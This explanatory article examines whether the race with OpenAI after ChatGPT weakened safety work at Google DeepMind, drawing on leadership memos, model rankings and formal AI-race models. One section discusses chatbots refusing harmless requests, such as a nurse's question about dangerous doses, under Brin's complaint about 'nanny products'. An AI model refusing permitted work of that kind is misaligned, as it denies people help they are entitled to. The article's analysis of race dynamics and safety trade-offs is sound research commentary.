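# Competitive pressure on Google after ChatGPT and its effect on safety at Google DeepMind

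## Google, DeepMind and what counts as a safety priority

Google DeepMind is the main artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory of Alphabet, the company that owns Google. It builds Gemini, the family of AI models behind Google's chatbot and the AI answers in Google Search. On 30 November 2022, a much smaller company, OpenAI, released the chatbot ChatGPT. Since then, Google has worked under competitive pressure, which is the incentive to release sooner or spend less on precaution because a rival may win users, revenue, staff or the technical lead. Whether moving faster has weakened the laboratory's safety work remains an open question.

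DeepMind began as an independent start-up in London, and Google bought it in January 2014. AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) cited press reports that put the price at between $400 million and $500 million; Google disclosed no figure. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that Google had also agreed to set up a board to oversee how the technology was used, so safety was a term of the sale almost nine years before ChatGPT. About three years after the purchase, The Guardian reported that DeepMind still refused to say who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had ever met. This leaves a poor baseline for showing that safety slipped after 2022, because outsiders knew about the earlier promise but almost nothing about how DeepMind kept it.

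For the next nine years Google had two leading AI research groups. DeepMind kept its own chief executive and its London base, while the Google Brain team sat inside Google Research. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the network design on which ChatGPT runs. But unlike OpenAI, Google had a search business to lose. It sells advertisements beside its search results, and a person who gets a finished answer from a chatbot has less reason to look at a page of results. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) traces the "code red" that Google declared in late 2022 to fear for this core business.

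In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind. In *Google DeepMind*, the announcement to staff, Pichai and Hassabis wrote that the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" and help Google build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". They expected the speed to come from having one focused team backed by Google's computing power, but didn't explain how the merger would improve safety. Research on "responsible AI" stayed in Google Research, outside the new laboratory, so later counts of Google DeepMind's safety staff may leave those researchers out.

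Four people come up repeatedly. Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Google and Alphabet. Sergey Brin, who co-founded Google, came out of retirement to work on its AI, and staff describe him as very hands-on. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and ran the merged laboratory until August 2026, when he became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He and Pichai told employees about the change in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, now runs it as senior vice president and reports to Pichai. The Information reported that he had already been running it day to day.

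### Three kinds of safety work

People who argue about safety at Google often mean different kinds of work, and competitive pressure can affect any one of them without affecting the others. Product safety means the filters, refusals and policies that stop a product from giving harmful or offensive output. Frontier risk evaluation means testing whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people.

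If a chatbot refuses too many harmless requests and loses users to a rival that refuses fewer, its product manager has a good commercial reason to loosen the product safety filters. The manager can do this without anyone changing the tests for help with biological weapons.

Cuts to frontier risk evaluation are harder to notice than cuts to content filters. An offensive answer can be in the newspapers within a day, so even a company in a hurry has reason to keep its filters, but no customer will notice if it cuts a weapons test from four weeks to one. Competition could therefore weaken these evaluations, though it did not have this effect on Google in autumn 2026, at least at first. On 28 October Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, then the top-ranked model in the world on one independent index. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, reports that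 Google gave it only to selected cybersecurity defenders and promised a broad release after more work on the guardrails. Google released it to them through Fairwind, a controlled-access programme. It had also used Fairwind in early September for a cybersecurity version of a smaller model, when its best model ranked tenth, according to Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*. Google therefore took this precaution both when it was far behind and when it was in front.

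But this precaution concerns only cyberattack and is no evidence about filters or long-term research. Three weeks after Carbon, Google also launched a slightly higher-scoring model, Gemini 4 Neon, and made it public on the first day. The guardrails may have been ready by then, or Google may not have wanted to wait any longer, but the dates alone don't show which.

Alignment research is the easiest of the three to cut quietly, since a product can usually ship without it. It needs researchers and computing power, and both are scarce. Shao, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, writes that from the start of 2026 Google directed more of its researchers' time and computing resources to Gemini's coding abilities, while the company said its computing supply was constrained. Shao does not say which teams received a smaller share. If alignment teams did, the filters and pre-release tests would have continued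 unchanged, and an outsider might have noticed only fewer papers a year or two later.

Factual reliability is on none of these lists, although people often count it as safety. Customers pay for it, so competition can improve it. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model makes up an answer when it fails to give the right one. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025), that model's rate was 88%. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), ten months later, the rate for Google's new model was 15%, the lowest among the leading models. Someone who counted reliability as safety would conclude that the race had made Gemini safer, but this rate doesn't measure whether Gemini can help with a cyberattack.

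### Google's position from 2022 to 2026

Google's lag has varied over time. The most convenient record of its position is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score. Artificial Analysis warns that the index has limitations and may not apply to every use. The tests also change between versions. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 73 in November 2025 to 48 in January 2026 because the newer version used harder tests. Ranks are therefore safer to compare across the period than scores.

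Google had been catching up since December 2022, and almost three years later it was still behind. VentureBeat's *Google unveils Gemini 3* puts its previous best model ninth on one index of AI models. Gemini 3 Pro took first place on 18 November 2025, three points above OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and gave Google its first lead on that index. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* page, which uses a separate index, also ranked the model first, out of 147 at its release. For a while OpenAI was the company under pressure, and Nolan writes that it declared a code red of its own.

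The lead was short. By January 2026 Gemini 3 Pro was third in a near-tie, two points behind the leader, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in*. Google regained first place on 19 February, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) puts its lead at four points over Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, the other main rival. Press accounts tend to omit this second lead. Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026), for instance, reports that Gemini briefly overtook its competitors in November and then fell back into "catch-up mode".

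Google did then fall behind. In April, as Anthropic previewed a powerful model called Claude Mythos, Brin urged hundreds of employees at a town hall to move faster, a person familiar with the remarks told Reuters. By mid-June, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top places, according to figures from Artificial Analysis (2026). Google's competing model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed its June date, and in August Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) described it as months behind schedule. Google reached its low point at the start of September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it seventh among laboratories, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and two Chinese companies.

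Google recovered in less than two months. Gemini 4 Argon matched OpenAI's best model on 30 September. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and Franzen report that Carbon took first place on 28 October, with 59 points against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Neon came third on 18 November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Neon scored one point more than Carbon, but OpenAI and Anthropic had both released stronger models in the three weeks between.

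Google's competitive position has shifted back and forth since 2022, which allows a rough test of whether pressure reduces safety effort. Had Google been behind throughout, it would have been impossible to separate the effect of pressure from that of other changes over those years. If pressure does reduce safety effort, effort should have recovered somewhat in the winter of 2025–26, fallen again in the summer and risen in October. A steady decline through all of these periods would point to some other cause. Steady effort throughout would suggest that pressure matters little, or that it never really eased.

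That last possibility is a problem for the test, because rank and pressure are different things. A company with a one-point lead may feel as much pressure as one that is three points behind, and falling to seventh may hurt Google less than others. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that winning on models is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google has its own chips, cloud business and applications and could do very well without the best model. In August 2026, with its flagship late, Google reported more than 950 million monthly users for the Gemini app. By one DeepMind engineer's account in Nolan, Google was also preoccupied in the summer of 2025 with protecting search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, both of which an index of model intelligence captures poorly.

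Google's leads lasted weeks or a few months. A company can decide in a day to hold a model back, but it can't hire or train a research team that fast. The test therefore suits quick decisions, such as how long to test a model or when to publish the results, much better than it suits headcounts or numbers of papers.

The reporting on Gemini 3.5 Pro gives little support to the reverse explanation, that Google fell behind because careful safety work takes time. It offers two other explanations, neither of which involves a safety test. The *Wall Street Journal*, as Shao relays it, found that Google discarded candidate models because they improved too little on the smaller Flash models, and three engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed a failure to prioritise coding.

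### What else changed

Even a close correlation between Google's rank and its safety effort would have other possible explanations, because several other things changed over the same years.

Governments passed laws, including the European Union's AI Act, which began to place duties on developers of general-purpose models in August 2025, three months before Google first took the lead. If Google documented Gemini 3 more fully than its predecessors, either the law or the lead could explain why.

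The models also became more capable. A system that is good at finding flaws in software calls for precautions that a 2023 chatbot did not. Franzen reports that Varun Mohan, who heads Google's coding product Antigravity, cited Carbon's ability to find and patch such flaws when explaining the model's staged release. So a rise in testing between 2023 and 2026 does not necessarily mean that Google gave safety a higher priority. The testing may only have kept up with the models' capabilities, or fallen slightly behind them.

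Google has grown to more than 190,000 people, according to a post by Jeff Dean, the chief scientist who left in August 2026, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Leadership Shuffle*. In a growing organisation, a safety team can gain members every year while its share of the staff falls. The 2023 merger makes such counts harder to compare, because "DeepMind" before April 2023 and "Google DeepMind" after it are different organisations. A similar but smaller problem arises in 2026. Kavukcuoglu formally took over in August and Google was back near the top by the end of September, so any change in safety practice that autumn could be due to the new leadership or to Google's stronger competitive position.

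Changes that all the laboratories made are the hardest to attribute. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Defense Department use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Nolan notes that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals, and that only Anthropic held out, after which the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Google's own place in the rankings can't explain a move that nearly every company made. Competition still might, since the companies all wanted the same customer and could see from Anthropic's treatment what might happen if they refused. Comparing Google with its rivals would therefore remove part of the effect being measured. Comparing Google with its own past avoids that problem, but the new laws and stronger models would again affect the result.

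## What models of competition predict about safety effort

Comparing Google with its own past requires some idea of how competition should affect a laboratory's precautions. Researchers have built formal models of AI races since at least 2013. In most of them, rivalry can reduce precaution. The models differ on whether the leader or the company behind cuts precautions first, and on whether it helps when rivals can see each other's progress.

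### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice*, a short technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses its safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

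Once a team wins the race, only its own precautions matter. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a losing team, where e is the team's enmity toward the rival. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

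Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's capability exceeds the second team's by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must drop its own safety to just under s − Δ. A team's safety is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so winning is worth about s − Δ to the second team. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value the second team places on a rival's success. The second team therefore stays behind as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader takes as much precaution as it can without tempting the second team to overtake, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or total safety (s = 1) if Δ is larger than e.

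In an example with two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the leader has a capability of 0.9 and the other team 0.5, so the lead is 0.4. The leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If the second team improves to 0.85 while the leader stays at 0.9, the lead shrinks to 0.05, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%, more than four times what it was. If the leader kept its safety level at 0.8, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.75, which is worth far more to it than the 0.4 it would get by staying behind.

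Greater enmity lowers safety in both cases. At an enmity of 1, even the large lead allows a safety level of only 0.4, while at 0.05 the small lead is enough for total safety.

To see what the number of teams and their knowledge do, one has to average over all the leads that chance might produce. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ is 1 and enmity is 0.5:

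| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here, but they make it safer when skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability. The zero depends on the numbers chosen (with an enmity of 1 it would be 50%), but ignorance is the safest condition throughout the model, because a team that doesn't know it is in a close race has no special reason to cut corners.

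That last result is fragile. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) models states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. Rivals take more precautions when they learn that they are far apart, but cut them sharply when they learn that they are close. On balance, the race is safer when rivals' positions are public than when they are private, unless a small lead nearly decides the winner. AI companies can see their positions in public rankings. Whether a close race makes them reckless depends on how much advantage a narrow lead gives them.

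### What later models change

Like the 2013 model, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes a race won by the first firm to finish. The goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches human ability across most mental tasks, and each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though the expected losses from reaching AGI outweigh the expected gains. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but with few competitors they can also make it safer, because each firm can then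 put more into both speed and safety.

Several other recent models leave out the choice of safety effort. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose only how fast to develop, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Both firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high enough, restraint can hold without government intervention. The firm that is behind then races to catch up, while the leader may go somewhat past the safe level and then pause. Secrecy hurts in this model, which is nearly the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 result. In the 2013 model, teams choose only once, so knowledge only tells them how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when a rival abandons restraint, but they respond too late if the rival's progress stays hidden for months.

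Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also holds safety effort fixed. In the model, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. The figures therefore illustrate a mechanism and are not evidence that real labs race this hard. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise takes the rate of safety learning as given. Models of this kind can predict whether Google would slow down, but not whether it would shrink a safety team while going at the same speed.

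The model closest to Google's situation in 2022 is in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), where two firms with similar technology can each launch now or spend a period on testing. The first to launch wins more of the market, so both may launch too early. But a launch also shows everyone whether the technology is safe, so each firm may prefer to let the other go first. When ChatGPT appeared, Google had not widely released its own chatbot, LaMDA. OpenAI's launch took users' attention, but it also showed Google how the public would react to a chatbot that makes mistakes. This removed part of Google's reason to wait, so a faster release after November 2022 is weaker evidence of lower standards than it seems.

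The one experiment on this question, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired 338 participants in a repeated game. A safe move advanced a player one step. An unsafe move advanced the player one and a half steps and paid more at once, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The results supported neither preregistered hypothesis, that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful or that their attitudes to risk would predict their choices. Exploratory analysis found that people played unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, and that players who were ahead tended to play safer. The first pattern is well supported in this data, but the second is statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). The players also risked only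 their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster would affect everyone. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether falling behind makes AI developers less safe, although people cite its title as if it did.

### Forces that favour precaution

Competition doesn't always lead companies to neglect safety. Pharmaceutical companies compete and still run trials. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that this is because customers, courts and regulators penalize them for unsafe products, which keeps safety above some minimum. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who wrote the paper while at OpenAI, think this minimum is lower in AI because buyers can't judge how safe a model is, developers themselves find safety hard to measure, and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought anything.

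Concern for reputation should restrain Google more than a start-up, and in December 2022 its executives said that it did. Gizmodo reported that Pichai and Jeff Dean, then head of the AI division, contrasted Google with smaller firms that had little to lose. Dean told staff that Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. But after Google put AI answers into Search, its head of Search, Liz Reid, told staff that the company would not hold features back over "occasional problems", though she also promised extensive testing, according to Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search*. Concern for reputation also protects people mainly from failures that they can see and trace to Google.

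Liability also gives companies an incomplete incentive to prevent harm. Askell and colleagues point out that a company can't pay out more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to a disaster that would bankrupt it. Google can pay far more than a start-up, so liability should make it more careful. But this works only where a victim can show who caused the harm, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

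Regulation can bind all the competitors at once, so no company falls behind by complying. But regulators need to understand the technology, and a badly designed rule can add to the danger. The effect of a common rule also depends on what it covers. For example, Google and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Gan notes that it commits them to safety controls and audits, but has no penalties and no limit on speed. The accord might raise safety effort without slowing anyone down.

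Business customers give AI companies a more ordinary incentive to invest in safety. Tsoy (2026), *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers a company that provides a model to competing firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies with a booking chatbot. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice costs the agency money, so the agencies invest in safety, and competition generally makes them invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little because it doesn't collect the full benefit. The paper covers only everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks. Customers also differ in how much safety and security they want, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, observes that a company's way of making money can raise or lower that demand. Google's customers include both banks that pay for its products and teenagers who use its chatbots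 for free.

Imitation can work in either direction. Askell and colleagues reduce it to a comparison. Let p be the chance that a rival is careful. A company earns a if both are careful, b if only it is, c if it skimps while the rival is careful, and d if both skimp. Being careful pays when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

Suppose two companies each get 4 if both are careful and 1 if both skimp on safety, while a company that skimps alone gets 3 and its careful rival gets 0. A company should then be careful if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful too. Anything that makes a rival's precautions visible, such as a published test, can therefore change its choice. If skimping alone gets 5 instead of 3, a company does better by skimping even when it is certain its rival will be careful. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors likewise find that one firm's credible commitment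 to caution leads rivals to slow down, though in Gan's model they slow only part of the way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is limited evidence these work in the long term.

### How well the assumptions fit Google

The prize is the part of the race model that fits Google worst. Google has so many other businesses that it loses much less by coming second than a developer in the model does. But the threat to its search revenue adds to the pressure to compete, since a company may fight harder to keep a business than to win a new one.

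Google's enmity also varies by rival. Google holds a large stake in Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), so it would share in the profits if Anthropic won but not if OpenAI did. A single value of e can't describe both relationships, and on this reasoning Google should feel more pressure from OpenAI's releases than from equally strong ones by Anthropic.

Askell and colleagues think AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead and nobody finally wins. The changes of leader since late 2025 look more like this than like a race with a finish line. A perpetual race makes cooperation easier because companies have repeated chances to punish or reward each other, but the pressure never ends. Askell and colleagues add that being first may be worth little, because a latecomer can learn from the pioneer's mistakes.

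The race model's most important assumption is its score, c − s, in which each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. This is often wrong for product safety and for the reliability that customers pay for. Tsoy assumes that extra safety training leaves a model just as useful. The benefits of some alignment research also offset the lost speed, since customers want a model that does what they intend. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon fits the assumption much better, because it takes time before a release and gives the customer nothing new. The race model should therefore describe frontier risk evaluation and long-term alignment research better than it describes filters.

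### Predictions

Four predictions follow, and the record at Google can count against each of them.

1. Google's quick decisions about safety, such as the length of a test, should get worse when the race is close. The models differ on what a narrow lead does. For Armstrong and colleagues a leader with a rival just behind cuts the most, while the experiment suggests that being in front brings some relief. Google's short leads in the winter of 2025–26 are the best chance to tell these apart. If its practice was the same in front, level and far behind, both accounts are in trouble.

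2. Cuts should fall first on work that customers can't see. Filters and factual reliability should hold steady or improve while frontier risk evaluation and long-term alignment research lose time, staff or computing power relative to the rest of the laboratory. A growing share for alignment research during a period of heavy pressure would be strong evidence against the theory.

3. Google's precautions should follow its rivals' precautions, up as well as down. The most direct evidence would be a written rule that makes what Google does depend on what other companies do. Precautions that Google kept after its rivals had dropped theirs would count against this.

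4. Google should favour rules that bind everyone while declining to slow down alone. Hassabis's support for pacing development fits this, but so would the same words from someone who cared only about profit, because common rules also relieve a company of the need to keep up. What would count against the prediction is a costly step that Google took by itself, such as delaying a finished model for safety reasons while a competitor shipped.

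## What Google's leaders told staff after ChatGPT

Since December 2022, Google's leaders have repeatedly told employees to respond faster to rivals. Google published a few of these messages, including the August 2026 note in which Pichai and Hassabis announced the change of leadership. The others leaked, either in full or only as one person's account of a meeting.

A message like this is good evidence of what its author wanted and the tone leaders set, but not of what any team did. Employees may ignore a memo, and a manager may have shortened a test weeks before anyone wrote one. Leaks are also a skewed sample, because the press reports a founder recommending 60-hour weeks but probably not a reminder to finish the safety tests. The absence of leaked reminders is therefore not evidence that nobody sent any.

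### The "code red" and the Green Lane

At an all-hands meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether ChatGPT was a "missed opportunity" for Google, and executives defended the company's caution, according to Slashdot. But that same month, about three weeks after ChatGPT's release, The New York Times reported that management had declared a "code red". The report was based on internal memos and audio the newspaper had obtained, according to ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*. The newspaper wrote that Pichai had "upended the work of numerous groups", and 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT* adds that Google was reassigning departments to develop and release AI prototypes and products. The push was to last until a conference in May 2023.

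The public knows this message only from press descriptions, and it is unclear who issued it. In January, The New York Times wrote that Pichai had declared the code red. He denied this in March, and The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (2023) attributes the declaration to "someone in management". His denial did not address whether employees had to shift time and resources to AI projects.

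A slide presentation described in The New York Times on 20 January gives a much fuller picture of what Google planned (Grant, 2023, *Google Calls in Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, reprinted by Khaleej Times). Grant does not say who wrote the slides or who they were for. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had met executives several times in December at Pichai's invitation and had approved plans to put more chatbot features into Search. Google intended to unveil more than 20 new products during 2023. On the day the article appeared, Alphabet announced about 12,000 job cuts, and Pichai told employees in a note that the aim was to match people and roles to "our highest priorities as a company".

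The presentation included a fast-track review process called the Green Lane, in which Google pushed employees who review the fairness and ethics of its technology to approve upcoming AI products more quickly. Google would also find ways for teams developing AI to conduct their own reviews, and it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take in a release.

The faster review Grant describes could mean less checking, or the same checking with a shorter wait. Self-review is more worrying, because a product team wants to launch and so has a reason to approve its own work that an independent reviewer does not. But the people who built a product usually know best where it fails, and someone else could still check their conclusions, though Grant does not report whether anyone would.

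In a plan to launch more products sooner, "recalibrate" almost certainly means accepting more risk, though the word itself could mean more or less. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that it obviously meant "increase". He added that OpenAI would accept less and less risk as its models grew more powerful. Altman was a competitor, and his company's release of ChatGPT had prompted Google to hurry.

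Google planned to relax its standards more for some products than for others. According to the article that Khaleej Times reprinted, accuracy, safety and getting rid of misinformation were priorities for the chatbot version of Search. For other products, Google would try to curb hate, toxicity, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them, for example by blocking certain words. It is reasonable to be strictest with the product that matters most, but the lower standard applied both to a wallpaper maker for phones and to a system that writes computer code, where a failure could do much more damage.

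Google was planning quicker reviews even though its own analysis gave it a reason to take more time. In that analysis, Google's tools did worse than OpenAI's at identifying hateful, toxic, sexual and violent content, and were less accurate than humans. OpenAI had reported its own results, so the true gap may have been different.

Google listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks, all of which could bring lawsuits or fines. The list did not include help with weapons or cyberattacks. That omission is less striking than it looks today, because the list dates from January 2023, 16 months before Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework, its written policy on severe risks from its models.

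Lily Lin, a Google spokesperson, replied that the company continued to test its AI internally "to make sure it's helpful and safe", and that it was considering the broader effects on society. Fortune (2023) also quotes her assurance about testing. It may well have been true, but it doesn't address the Green Lane, self-review or the meaning of "recalibrate", and a company can test every product while accepting worse results than before. Around the end of January, CNBC reported another internal memo, in which Google asked one of its AI teams to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT".

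Pichai went further in the March interview, with a New York Times podcast. "You will see us be bold and ship things," he said, but Google would be "very responsible" in how it did so. Nearly 2,000 technology leaders and researchers had just called for developers to pause work on powerful AI for at least six months. Pichai thought their warning was worth hearing but would not commit to slowing down. He also described the "whiplash" of hearing some people urge Google to take bigger risks while others told it to be more careful. He was speaking to the public, so the interview is weaker evidence of what he was telling employees.

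These early messages all concern Google's products and came before the April 2023 merger that created Google DeepMind. They show how rushed Google was at the time, but they are not evidence about DeepMind's own research or testing.

### Brin's memo of February 2025

On the evening of Wednesday 26 February 2025, Brin posted a note to the employees who work on Gemini. The New York Times' *Google's Sergey Brin Asks Workers to Spend More Time In the Office* (2025) first reported it, and a Google spokeswoman declined to comment. The Verge's *Google's cofounder tells AI staff to stop 'building nanny products'* published the full text a day later and described the recipients as hundreds of people in Google DeepMind. Readers can therefore check the exact wording of this memo, but not of the 2023 presentation or Brin's 2026 memo.

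Brin's influence was informal. He sat on the board but held no executive post, and Hassabis ran the laboratory. But Brin was closely involved. Fortune (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that he was coming to work three or four times a week in 2023, and according to The New York Times he sometimes filed code requests himself. Hassabis later described this hands-on return as "fantastic". Brin's recommendations in the memo did not change any official rule, and Google continued to require three days a week in the office.

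Brin's note, about 460 words long, begins by praising two years of work on Gemini and then says that "competition has accelerated immensely and the final race to AGI is afoot". He thinks Google has everything it needs to win if it can "turbocharge" its efforts, and he goes on to make nine short points.

Brin expects AGI to arrive through "takeoff", meaning AI that improves itself, probably with a lot of human help at first. He therefore cares most about Gemini's ability to write code, and he thinks it must work on Google's internal code. He wants staff to become the most efficient programmers and AI scientists in the world by using their own AI.

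He says that, in his experience, about 60 hours a week is "the sweet spot of productivity". He warns that some people who work much longer burn out or lose creativity, while the few who do the bare minimum are unproductive and can demoralise everyone else. He recommends that staff be in the office at least every weekday and that people on the same task sit in the same place. He also recommends having as few reporting lines as possible across countries, cities and buildings, and giving each group clear responsibilities.

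His technical advice is to keep things simple. If a written instruction is enough to get the right behaviour from a model, staff should use one instead of training a separate version. Ideally, Google would have a single model that it could prompt for every use. Safety testers would then have fewer versions to check, but any flaw they missed could reach every product.

Under the heading "Speed", Brin says he wants fast products, models and internal tools, and complains about waiting 20 minutes to run a bit of Python code on Borg, the system that runs jobs on Google's computers. He does not ask for earlier release dates or shorter testing before a release.

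Two of Brin's points deal with quality. He asks staff to make sure that everything works, including evaluations, data sources and messages in internal tools. He also wants them to try many ideas in small experiments before scaling them up. He thinks too much work at large scale leads people to make minor adjustments and tune a model to particular evaluations, when Google needs "real wins that scale".

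In the final point, "No punting", Brin writes that Google "can't keep building nanny products". He says its products are "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds", and that Google needs capable products and should trust its users. "Punts" here seems to mean the chatbot declining or dodging a request.

Brin does not mention alignment research or frontier risk evaluation in the note, and the words "safety", "alignment" and "risk" do not appear in it. He mentions "evals" twice, asking that they work properly and warning against overfitting to them, but both times he is writing about the general quality of the work.

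Brin's silence on alignment is more telling than it would be in a memo about office attendance alone, because he puts self-improving AI at the top of his list and treats it purely as the way to win. Alignment research matters a great deal for such a system, since people may no longer be able to check each change it makes to itself. Still, a short note on productivity can't cover everything. Brin also leaves out money, chips, Google Search and the name of every rival, and nobody would conclude that he didn't care about those.

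### What Brin meant by "nanny products"

The sentences about filters can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, Brin was complaining about refusals that protect nobody. For example, if a nurse asks a chatbot which dose of a common medicine is dangerous, in order to avoid it, a refusal makes the product worse without making any patient safer.

Brin's wording mostly supports the narrow reading. "Nanny" implies overprotection, so his complaint is about excess. He contrasts filters and punts with "capable products", and nearly everything else in the note is about improving Gemini or making its developers more productive. heise's *Sweet spot* likewise explains the phrase as referring to products with filters and refusals, and to Brin's view that Google should trust users more.

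On the broad reading, the memo's message to staff was that caution would hurt their standing, whatever Brin intended. The Verge found it "telling" that Brin, who had attended Donald Trump's inauguration with Pichai, was now using his power "to seemingly push for removing Gemini's guardrails". The text also gives this reading some support. Brin doesn't distinguish between a filter that frustrates the nurse and one that stops a poisoner, though he could have done so in a single clause, and his phrase "of various kinds" could cover both. He also makes the complaint in the same memo where he rebukes colleagues for working too little and announces the final race.

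A researcher on Gemini might want another week to study a worrying test result. The memo doesn't forbid this, but some researchers would hesitate to ask, because they would be asking people who had just read one of the company's founders on the need to turbocharge and had read nothing from him in favour of waiting.

The two readings are compatible, because one is about what Brin meant and the other is about how employees would take it. The text better supports the narrow reading of what he meant, and nothing in it suggests that he was thinking of frontier risk evaluation. The text cannot show how it affected employees. That would take accounts from people who worked on refusals or tests, and establishing whether Google then loosened the filters would take evidence of how the models behaved.

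Brin's complaint was about the filters, which also complicates the prediction that a company in a hurry will protect its filters and cut the tests that the public doesn't see. Competition can push product safety in either direction, depending on whether offensive answers or needless refusals are hurting the company more at the time. Brin did not complain about how long frontier tests take before a release.

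### "The very first AGI"

Brin repeated the aim in public three months later. At Google's developer conference in May 2025, he made an unscheduled appearance in a conversation between Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Alex Kantrowitz, who runs the publication Big Technology. "We fully intend that Gemini will be the very first AGI," Brin said. VentureBeat, which reported the remark, called it the first time a Google executive had openly stated an intention to win the race to AGI, although Brin wasn't an executive.

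Kantrowitz asked whether AGI would come before or after 2030. Brin answered "before" and Hassabis "just after". Brin joked that Hassabis was "sandbagging", or deliberately aiming low. VentureBeat treats the exchange as a sign of a deep tension between speed and scientific care, but the forecasts are weak evidence for that, since they could be only a year or two apart.

Hassabis and Brin seem to differ more in their standards for AGI than in their dates for it. Hassabis said that a system would have to be far more consistent than those available at the time to count as AGI. He said a team of experts should need a couple of months to find an obvious flaw in it, whereas one person could find one in existing systems within minutes. A laboratory that applied this standard would have to spend a long time looking for failures before it claimed to have built AGI. Brin offered no comparable test in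 the remarks that VentureBeat quotes.

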